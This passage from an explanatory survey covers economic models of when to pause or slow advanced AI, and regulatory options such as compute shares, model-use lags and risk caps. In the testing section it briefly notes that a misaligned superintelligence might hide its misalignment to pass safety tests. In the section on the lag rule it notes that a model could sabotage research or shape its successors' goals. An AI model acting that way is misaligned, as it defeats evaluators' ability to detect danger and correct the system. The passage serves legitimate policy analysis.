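| Next year | 25% |
| Next 5 years | 5% (10% in half the scenarios) |
| After that | 2% |

Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, in which the system becomes ready after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. The risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years of a pause. If the system is ready now and the third stage brings progress of 5 percent a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 percent or more.

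Bostrom assumed that progress slows down at exactly those three points. Across the eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 pauses that are longer than zero end at one of them. Binder's rule explains this, because when safety progress slows, further waiting achieves less and the risk at which to launch jumps. With a 3 percent discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, this threshold rises from about 12 percent to about 37 percent when the second stage ends and the third begins. Any system whose risk is between those two values should launch at that moment. The short pauses therefore mostly reflect the assumed timetable. If the second stage lasted three years instead of one, a system with a starting risk of 50 percent should wait through all three years.

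Bostrom then also lets the decision-maker shorten the time it takes to build the system. Suppose building it would normally take ten years, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work before the system exists lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. The best plan is to get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 would cut the risk to about 16 percent, but about 22 percent of people now alive would die during those ten years. By Binder's measure, the chance of living to see a successful launch is about 72 percent on the fast path and 64 percent on the slow one.

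This is the basis of Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. The case for haste depends mostly on the windfall. In the same example, the best launch is 1.3 years away with the windfall, but would be about nine years away, close to the normal date, if safety progress stayed at 5 percent a year throughout.

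Bostrom's reasons for expecting a windfall are plausible, but his percentages are only illustrative. In his model, a system built in a hurry also brings the same windfall as one built slowly, and its owners can hold it back while they study it. Gan finds that pausing later is better than pausing earlier only when stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost its value.

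The second half of the advice is easier to act on than the first. Bostrom expects that when the capability arrives will depend largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. Company leaders and policymakers may have more control over a pause before release, and he thinks a small change in the length of that pause would matter more than an equally small change in the arrival date.

The best length for a pause also depends on how likely people are to die during it. Nearly superintelligent systems might help people make biological weapons or destabilise governments. If mortality doubled when the system became ready, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 percent would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years in the scenario where the system is ready now. If medicine instead cut mortality to the level of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would rise to 18 years, or to 34 years with a discount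 rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom also imagines people becoming confident that the rate of ageing will drop by 90 percent within five years. Fewer of them would then die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a 10-year wait at today's mortality.

### Launching on test results

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and can also show how dangerous it is. The models above combine these effects in a single rate of progress. Bostrom's testing model separates them, and its solution is a policy for deciding when to launch rather than a fixed launch date.

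The system's initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, but the decision-maker doesn't know which. All seven are equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work lowers the risk on the same timetable as before, and researchers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the system's risk at the time, so a system with a 76 percent risk fails about three times in four.

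If the system is ready now, the first test comes after a little over two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the seven possible risk levels, giving more weight to those that made the result likely. The average risk drops to about 24 percent after a pass and rises to about 64 percent after a fail. One result is weak evidence, but several in a row can distinguish a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one. It is much harder to tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because systems with those risks pass 90 and 80 percent of the time.

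Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the last possible date in steps of about 18 days. At each step he compares the value of launching with that of waiting for more progress and test results. He then compares this policy with the best fixed launch date for someone with the same initial uncertainty but no tests. The table covers the two scenarios in which the system is ready now.

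| Progress in the third stage | Method | Average wait | Average risk at launch | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Fixed date | 3.9 years | 22.9% | – |
| 5% a year | Tests | 5.1 years | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 10% a year | Fixed date | 6.3 years | 15.4% | – |
| 10% a year | Tests | 4.2 years | 16.9% | 3.0% |

In the slower scenario, testing makes the average launch later and safer. In the faster one, it makes the average launch two years earlier and slightly riskier. The decision-maker is still better off, because without tests every system would have to wait 6.3 years in case it was one of the dangerous ones.

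A fixed launch date makes all seven systems wait equally long. With tests, the average wait in the slower scenario is 1.4 years for a system that starts at 1 percent risk, 4.9 years for one that starts at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99 percent. The policy still leads to serious mistakes. The safest system waits more than a year only to confirm that its risk is low. The most dangerous one would still carry a risk of roughly 38 percent after 8.9 years, but by then safety work lowers the risk by only 2 percent a year, and the best policy is often to stop waiting.

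The gains in the other six scenarios are smaller, and the smallest is 0.06 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix. But real tests could also be worse than he assumed, because a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, as Häggström warns. A dangerous system could then pass as often as a safe one, and a pass would be no evidence of safety. The value of testing also depends on whether the people in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

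### How well the models hold up

All of these models have a single launch. Bostrom acknowledges that the real process may consist of many small advances and releases, but expects the same trade-offs to apply. The basic comparison between safety gained and lives lost probably still applies. The advice about pausing is harder to apply, because it requires a recognisable point at which the system is ready but not yet widely used. If companies release each improvement as they make it, much of the danger and benefit may arrive before anyone agrees that this point has come.

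They also have a single decision-maker who can delay the launch for as long as necessary. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI. Bostrom warns that attempts to impose a pause could backfire.

The rate of safety progress, r, is the least certain input. Researchers can estimate m quite accurately by counting deaths, but nobody has measured r for a system that doesn't exist yet. Two experts could easily disagree about whether r is 2 or 5 percent a year, and in Binder's example with a 50 percent starting risk, going from 2 to 5 percent changes the best decision from launching at once to waiting eight years.

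Houlden measures AI's benefit mainly by consumption instead of lifespan, and also finds that the case for a pause depends heavily on how much it reduces risk. In the model, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, which a six-month pause lowers to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. It adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 percent in unfavourable cases.

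The models also differ on whether a launch should ever be ruled out. In Binder's model, it never should be, because a constant background hazard eventually kills everyone and any chance of success is better than none. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best if the risk is above a threshold and safety work cannot reduce it. The threshold is 97 percent without discounting, but only about 44 percent at a 3 percent discount rate if life after the launch is no better than before.

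If the risk falls even very slowly, it is better to launch eventually than never, though often after an absurdly long wait. At the same discount rate, the launch should wait 142 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, and 825 years if it starts at 99 percent. Only about 3 percent of people now alive would survive 142 years at the model's constant mortality, and in reality nobody would, so for them a wait that long is the same as a permanent ban.

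Another reader of Bostrom's paper feared that a reasonable wait could also become endless. If the best wait is three years, people who repeat the calculation a year later might get three years again, and so on forever. This doesn't happen in the basic model as long as safety improves, because the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a fixed level. After one year, two years of the wait remain.

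Bostrom describes two ways people could keep postponing a launch. They may plan to launch but balk when the time comes, because they dread immediate dangers far more than distant ones. Or the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, since others like them will replace them as they age. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if one dominant company or an international body could choose the date alone.

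## How pausing and slowing change the total risk

In the launch models, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a delay never makes AI itself more dangerous. But while companies wait for better AI systems, they keep using their existing ones, which can also do harm. A slower pace prolongs that exposure. Whether slowing down lowers the total risk depends on where the danger comes from and what improves in the extra time.

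### State and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard accumulates for as long as a technology exists at a given level of capability. Countries with nuclear weapons run some risk of nuclear war every year, even if their weapons never improve. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher capability, however long the advance takes. Training the strongest AI model yet carries step hazard because nobody knows beforehand how it will behave.

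Gan adds up both kinds of danger over levels of capability instead of over months:

Cumulative hazard = sum of (time at each level × state hazard at that level) + sum of the step hazards

Suppose a technology reaches a new level through an advance with a step hazard of 0.10, then stays there for 12 months at a state hazard of 0.01 a month. The cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, which is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the technology stays at that level for 24 months. The step hazard is still 0.10, but the cumulative hazard rises to 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34, which is a 29 percent chance.

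A pause by itself postpones the next step without making it safer, and state hazard continues in the meantime. If there are no other effects, slowing down can only raise the risk, unless development stops for good before the more dangerous steps. A case for slowing therefore needs another reason, such as productive safety research during the extra time, or evidence that fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones.

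### The argument that faster growth is safer

State hazard can even be a reason to hurry. In a 2019 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but end this period sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough, moving faster lowers the total risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If it never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping permanently also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Sending the world back to 1924 would lower the danger for a while,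 but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

They then argue that the danger should eventually fall because, as in Jones's model, people value survival more relative to consumption as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then declines, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one proposed for pollution. The hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival only if the curvature parameter γ is above 1.

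In one illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of exposure at little more than 0.1 percent a year.

The argument can fail in several ways. A summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports the objection that Aschenbrenner's original model attributes the danger to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes the danger depend directly on technology, and they believe it survives this criticism. But it assumes that governments respond optimally to danger, given how much they value the future. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and they cite work by Shulman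 and Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from this ideal.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI runs the world and nobody reduces existential risk. Faster growth then raises the hazard. If the hazard climbs towards a fixed ceiling and stays there, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth makes it happen sooner.

The argument assumes that every technology affecting the danger speeds up together, which is its most important limitation for AI policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve at the same rate however fast technology grows. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival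 is impossible. Frontier AI could resemble this case if its capabilities advance in months while laws and safety methods take years. The argument is therefore much stronger against slowing all economic growth than against slowing one dangerous technology.

Total risk also depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Suppose the step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to some power. If the power is 1, moving twice as fast doubles the monthly hazard but halves the time, so the total step hazard is unchanged. If the power is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total step hazard doubles.

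When the power is 2, an intermediate speed is safest. At speed v, each unit of capability takes 1/v months, so its state hazard is h/v, where h is the monthly rate. Its step hazard is k × v, where k measures how dangerous the steps are. The sum is smallest at v = √(h/k), so the safest speed rises with h and falls with k. Allowing for wealth and protective technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and could easily be high.

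According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state hazard of the world before advanced AI was low compared with the step hazard of AI itself. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. If he was right, taking more time to prepare for advanced AI would add little danger.

### Safety knowledge and Gan's scenario

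Gan's model gives slowing down a possible benefit by treating safety knowledge as a stock that researchers build up over time. Methods for aligning and testing today's models keep protecting people from later, stronger ones. The hazard in any month is:

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. A month's pause now adds a month of exposure to the current model, but it proportionally reduces all the hazard still to come.

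Gan quantifies this trade-off with a scenario based on a worked example from the AI Futures Project. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Progress accelerates throughout this period, called the "takeoff", because AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
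|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Risk under regulation that caps each company's risk | About 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Lead over the closest rival | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the US halted |
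| Cut in later hazard per month of safety research | 8.3% | Gan's fit to the two risk figures |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Mix of dangers at full speed | Half state, half step | Gan's assumption |

These figures are subjective estimates. The AI Futures Project offers its own as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers found median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

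Gan fitted the 8.3 percent figure to the AI Futures Project's guess of a 40 percent risk, rather than measuring the productivity of safety research. He treats the regulated path as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research and no growth in computing power. Twelve monthly cuts of 8.3 percent multiply all later hazard by 0.356, which reduces the full-speed total from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the sum of 0.511 gives a 40 percent risk. If the guess had been 60 percent, the fitted productivity would have been much lower.

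At full speed, the hazard climbs from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. An early pause therefore looks very attractive if safety research works as well as the fit implies. The first month of waiting adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard and removes about 0.119.

### If safety research achieves nothing

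Gan also works out the risk if safety research produces no useful knowledge. Any change in risk then comes only from how long AI spends at each level. The risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Limit capability research to 7.7% of computing power instead of 50% | Up 5.4 points |
| Do AI research only with models that are 21 months old | Up 16.8 points |
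| Pause for 12 months at the start | Down 4.7 points |
| Pause for 12 months, starting at about month 13 | No change |
| Pause for 12 months, starting later than that | Up |
| Move computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing capability research | No change |

The limit on research computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. AI spends longer at every level, so state hazard rises while step hazard stays the same. The increase is moderate because most of the added time comes early, when the models are less dangerous. Gan's equations imply that AI spends about 2.5 times as long at the lowest level as it would without the limit, but only about 1.3 times as long at the highest. Forcing researchers to use old models raises state hazard more because it slows progress most near the end, when the newest models are far ahead of the old ones and state hazard is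 highest.

The early pause lowers the total risk because computing power keeps growing while development stops. Computing power quadruples in a year, which in the scenario doubles the speed of research. After the pause, the company therefore moves through the dangerous later levels faster than it would have without the pause. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster finish removes 0.201. The year-long pause delays the final level by only about five months.

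The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the model people are exposed to during it. A pause reduces the risk afterwards by about the same amount whenever it starts, but the risk during the pause grows with a later start and equals that reduction if the pause starts at month 12.8. If computing power also stood still during the pause, the risk afterwards would not fall, and even a pause at the start would raise the total risk by about 0.7 points.

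Gan checks the results with a 36-month takeoff. The effects are smaller but go in the same direction. The limit on research raises the risk by 1.7 points, and the early pause lowers it by 2.3 points. The date after which a pause raises the risk moves to month 30.

Whether limiting capability research lowers the risk depends on how productive safety research is. At the fitted productivity, the limit combined with a safety share of 25 percent cuts the risk by 59 points. The same combination cuts the risk by 15 points if safety research is a quarter as productive, but raises it by nearly 5 points if safety research is a hundredth as productive. The effect of a pause also depends on how companies use the spare computing power. A 12-month pause cuts the risk by 55 points if researchers use that power for safety work, but by only 12 if it all serves customers.

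### Overhang

In the table, the early pause is safer because development catches up quickly afterwards, but many critics of pauses fear this catch-up. They call the problem an overhang, meaning unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. In one, chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, and the advances afterwards could be more explosive and more dangerous than steady progress would have been. People would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous models, which would make them impossible to control.

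The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" and worries about it more under an international agreement, which might last for years or decades, than under a national pause of about a year.

Gan's result in favour of the early pause assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to speed. Under that assumption, catching up quickly doesn't make the steps more dangerous in total, and it shortens exposure to the most dangerous models. If a faster pace leaves researchers less time to notice and fix each problem, step hazard could rise more steeply than speed.

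In a rough calculation with Gan's equations, the early pause would raise the risk by nearly 3 points, instead of lowering it by 4.7, if doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly step hazard. The pause would make no difference if the hazard roughly tripled. Nobody has measured how speed affects this hazard for frontier AI, so the model can't show whether an overhang makes a pause dangerous.

A regulator could avoid the jump by also controlling the pace after the pause. A company with four times the computing power could follow its original path by using an eighth of it for capability research instead of half. But if safety research achieves nothing, this would also remove the benefit of a faster finish, and the pause would only add exposure. Controlling the pace is therefore most useful if safety research works or if fast steps are especially dangerous.

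### Early or late delay

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI down late in the takeoff. It thinks that moving too quickly is most dangerous then, and that an extra month is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with safety research and government. It therefore criticises a constant limit on research computing power, which adds most of the extra time when AI capabilities are still low. Bostrom's advice to pause after building a system but before releasing it also relies on having a better system to study.

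In Gan's main scenario, it is better to delay early. If safety research continues at its usual level, the value of waiting an extra month falls throughout the takeoff and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

Gan tests the two conditions that could favour a later pause, rising research productivity and fading early knowledge. In these tests, the company pauses for 12 months, devotes part of the pause to safety research, and then resumes its original pace. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

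| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

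Even in the last row, waiting to start the pause gains only about 3 points. The exact start month therefore matters much less than whether there is a pause at all, unless the pause comes very late. With a 36-month takeoff, the best start time in the last row moves to month 26, and the gain from waiting grows to about 6 points.

The disagreement is partly about what happens to the dangerous model during a late pause. Gan assumes the company keeps running the model. If a company caught a model behaving dangerously, the AI Futures Project would want it withdrawn until good protections exist, and Bostrom's pause comes before full release. If withdrawing the model removed most of its state hazard, a late pause would be much safer than it appears from Gan's figures.

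Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger continues, safety knowledge gained near the end of the takeoff keeps protecting people afterwards. In that case, the rule that makes researchers use old models, which mostly delays the later stages, cuts the risk by 30 points instead of 7.

Starting early has practical advantages. The AI Futures Project points out that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might recognise the danger only after AI has passed a more dangerous milestone. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give regulators experience. But Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to accept another when it would help. A mild early slowdown, meant partly as practice for a stricter one, would reduce the danger of waiting too long without using up much time or public patience.

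### Changing the order instead of the speed

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A society can do this by delaying dangerous technologies, bringing protective ones forward, or both. It may not have to change the overall pace of progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes it easier to engineer pathogens. They think this may well reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly says that spending a larger share of resources on safety could lower the peak of the risk curve without changing economic growth. The commenter thinks most people worried about existential risk are already trying to do this.

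The idea fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, in which technology becomes fatal because it advances faster than protection against it. Their case for growth is therefore compatible with the case for slowing a particular technology. They support well-targeted measures that reduce risk without slowing broader progress much.

In Gan's scenario, the purest version of the policy moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. This cuts the risk of catastrophe by 29 percentage points at the fitted productivity, without delaying any capability milestone. Across ten assumptions about how safety research works, the reduction ranges from 7 to 44 points. If safety research achieves nothing, the policy wastes computing power but doesn't prolong exposure to dangerous models.

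A policy that also slows capability research can achieve about twice as much in the main scenario, but it uses the whole 12-month lead and does more harm if the safety research fails. Moving resources into safety research is the safer first step when nobody knows how productive that research is.

The main difficulty is the overlap between safety research and capability research. Gan finds that if a fifth of the computing power meant for safety also advances capabilities, the benefit of the shift falls only slightly, from 29 to 28 points. A bigger problem could be companies deliberately labeling ordinary capability research as safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research they label as safety work. A company that used the computing power to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the gains with its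 competitors.

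## Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government that wants to slow AI down needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that pacing has become popular before anyone knows what it would mean in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending a particular way of doing it. The AI Futures Project published four fairly concrete options in August 2026.

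A regulator would want the chosen rule to guarantee that the monthly risk never exceeds a stated level and that any delay is too short for a rival to overtake. Gan calls these limits a risk ceiling and a development deadline, and works out when a single rule can meet both.

### The four options

| Option | Example | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody uses computing power to train or improve models |
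| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the company uses for AI research |
| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

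The AI Futures Project would start with the pause because it is the simplest to enforce, then replace it with the minimum shares or the lag, and eventually move to the risk cap.

The minimum shares let companies keep earning money while leaving about 5 percent of their computing power for capability research. A company could cheat by serving a "customer" that generates training data and sells it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the accounts, although interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

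To enforce the lag, auditors have to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research. The lag would delay a model's opportunity to sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public would also get each model before the company's researchers could use it in their work. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, counts the lag from the last change to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would also cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research. Both limits would start in April 2027.

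Nearly all of these rules need reliable records of what a company does with its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even the lag needs them, since a company could break any such rule on chips that nobody monitors. More recently, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed combining audited records with a 15 percent cap on capability research. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself. In the full version of the proposal, they concede that basic audits wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

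The risk cap requires the most judgement. Several outside organisations would forecast the danger from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their forecasts. The cap has to rely on forecasts because measuring the harm after an irreversible catastrophe would be too late. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal regime if the assessors do their job well, because it rewards anything that lowers the danger. A company could stay under the cap by switching to a less efficient but safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, and it could move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety.

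The example of 1 percent a month is lenient. The group itself points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

The pause, the minimum shares and the lag control the inputs to AI research. In Gan's model, these inputs determine when each capability arrives, whatever safety research achieves, so the regulator knows the delay in advance but not the risk. A risk cap limits the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. A company that reaches the cap has to slow down until its safety knowledge catches up, which can take years if safety research is unproductive.

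Gan compares the two kinds of rule at different levels of safety productivity. A productivity of 1 is the fitted value from his main scenario, which is an 8.3 percent cut in later hazard per month. He adjusts the underlying danger so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety productivity | Delay under the risk cap | Risk of catastrophe under the cap | Delay under minimum shares | Risk of catastrophe under minimum shares |
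|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |

At low productivity, the risk cap makes a catastrophe more likely than it would be at full speed. The cap limits the risk in each month but not the number of months, so a company that spends years just below the cap can face more total risk than one that finishes quickly. The increase partly reflects Gan's adjustment. If the models are equally dangerous in every row and only safety productivity changes, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the cap lowers that to 88.1 percent. The delay is then even longer, at almost 33 months.

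The comparison is also slightly biased against risk caps, because Gan's simulated company does no extra safety research until it reaches the cap, which at full speed happens in month 13. A real company that expected to reach the cap could prepare for it.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities*. He asked whether a regulator should control an activity by setting its price, as a pollution tax does, or its quantity, as an emission standard does. A regulator who knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result either way. If the costs are uncertain, setting a price leaves the quantity uncertain, and fixing the quantity instead leaves the cost uncertain.

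Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is:

Advantage = σ² × (B″ + C″)/(2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises as output grows. B″ is how steeply the benefit of an extra unit changes, and it is negative because extra units become less useful. A quantity limit is better when the benefit falls more steeply than the cost rises. If C″ is 1 and B″ is −3, setting a price is worse than setting a quantity by σ². If C″ is 3 and B″ is −1, setting a price is better, but only by a ninth of σ². This fits Weitzman's impression that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

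Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might get the job done cheaply, but too few planes might turn up. Ordering the flights is better, because a shortage would be much worse than some wasted money.

Gan's rules don't involve a price, but the same reasoning suggests that a regulator should fix whichever outcome would do the most damage if it went wrong. If a rival would overtake after exactly 12 months and gain a decisive advantage, a thirteenth month of delay would do far more harm than the twelfth, which favours fixing the dates. If any risk above some level is intolerable, the regulator should fix the level of risk. With advanced AI, too much delay and too much risk could both be disastrous, so a regulator has good reason to limit both.

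A tax on AI research is an alternative to both limits. The AI Futures Project mentions taxes and subsidies as possible tools, but all four of its options are hard limits. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that a sufficiently detailed schedule of taxes can beat a quantity limit. Kang (2026) notes this objection in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a paper that shares Weitzman's title, but finds that a limit is still best for a regulator who knows only the average harm and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. In AI, the companies most willing to pay the tax may also be doing the most dangerous research. If the regulator knew that the companies most willing to pay tended to be the safer ones, a uniform tax could be better.

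### When both promises are possible

Gan tests whether any rule could keep both limits. He caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. Under his deadline, no capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. The 12 months comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of the US lead. But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage is its computing power, which is nine times China's.

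The test has four steps.

1. *How far the hazard must fall.* Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
2. *How fast research can achieve this.* A company normally spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. Spending all of it would mean 20 times as much, but because Gan assumes diminishing returns, safety knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all 5.8 would take 17.2 months.
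3. *How much time is available.* Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12, which makes 30 months.
4. *How low productivity can be.* At half the fitted productivity, the research would take 34.4 months, which is too long. The lowest productivity that could work is 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

The general formula is:

Lowest possible productivity = ln(final hazard/cap)/(fastest learning rate × months available)

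In the scenario, this equals 4.05/(0.236 × 30), where 0.236 is the monthly growth of safety knowledge when all computing power goes to safety research at the fitted productivity.

If the regulator can't rule out a productivity below 0.57, no rule can guarantee both limits. Pausing earlier or slowing down differently doesn't help, because the company still has to produce the same safety knowledge and can't produce it any faster. The regulator can only relax one of the limits or find a way to improve the final model or the research. Doubling the limit on risk removes one of the 5.8 halvings and lowers the minimum productivity to about 0.47. Allowing 24 months of delay instead of 12 lowers it to about 0.41.

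Gan gets the same minimum when he assumes that the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, but only because he tightens the cap in proportion. At 10 percent, the cap is 0.0037 a month. Someone who thinks the risk is that low and accepts the original cap would find both promises much easier to keep. With a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, the minimum falls slightly, to 0.50.

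Passing the test doesn't prove that a suitable rule exists, because the calculation lets the company spend all its computing power on safety research for the whole 30 months, which would leave none for developing AI.

### Learning first

Gan finds a policy, which he calls "learn-then-replay", that keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and its models get no more capable. It then develops AI along the path it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late.

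The policy works because computing power quadruples during the year of learning. The company can then follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the hazard stays below the cap until the last step, when it reaches the cap without exceeding it.

The policy needs a productivity of 0.69, rather than 0.57, mainly because of step hazard. The test included only the danger of operating the final model, but the last advance towards that model doubles the hazard, so the company needs to halve it once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither rule out a policy nor provide one.

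At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Its main drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. The five-year loss looks small because services at full speed would be worth over 13 times as much over five years as over two.

If the regulator is confident that productivity is at least the fitted value, a less demanding version is possible. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The table compares this with two versions in which the company learns for a full year.

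| Policy | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Risk at the fitted productivity | Loss of services over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

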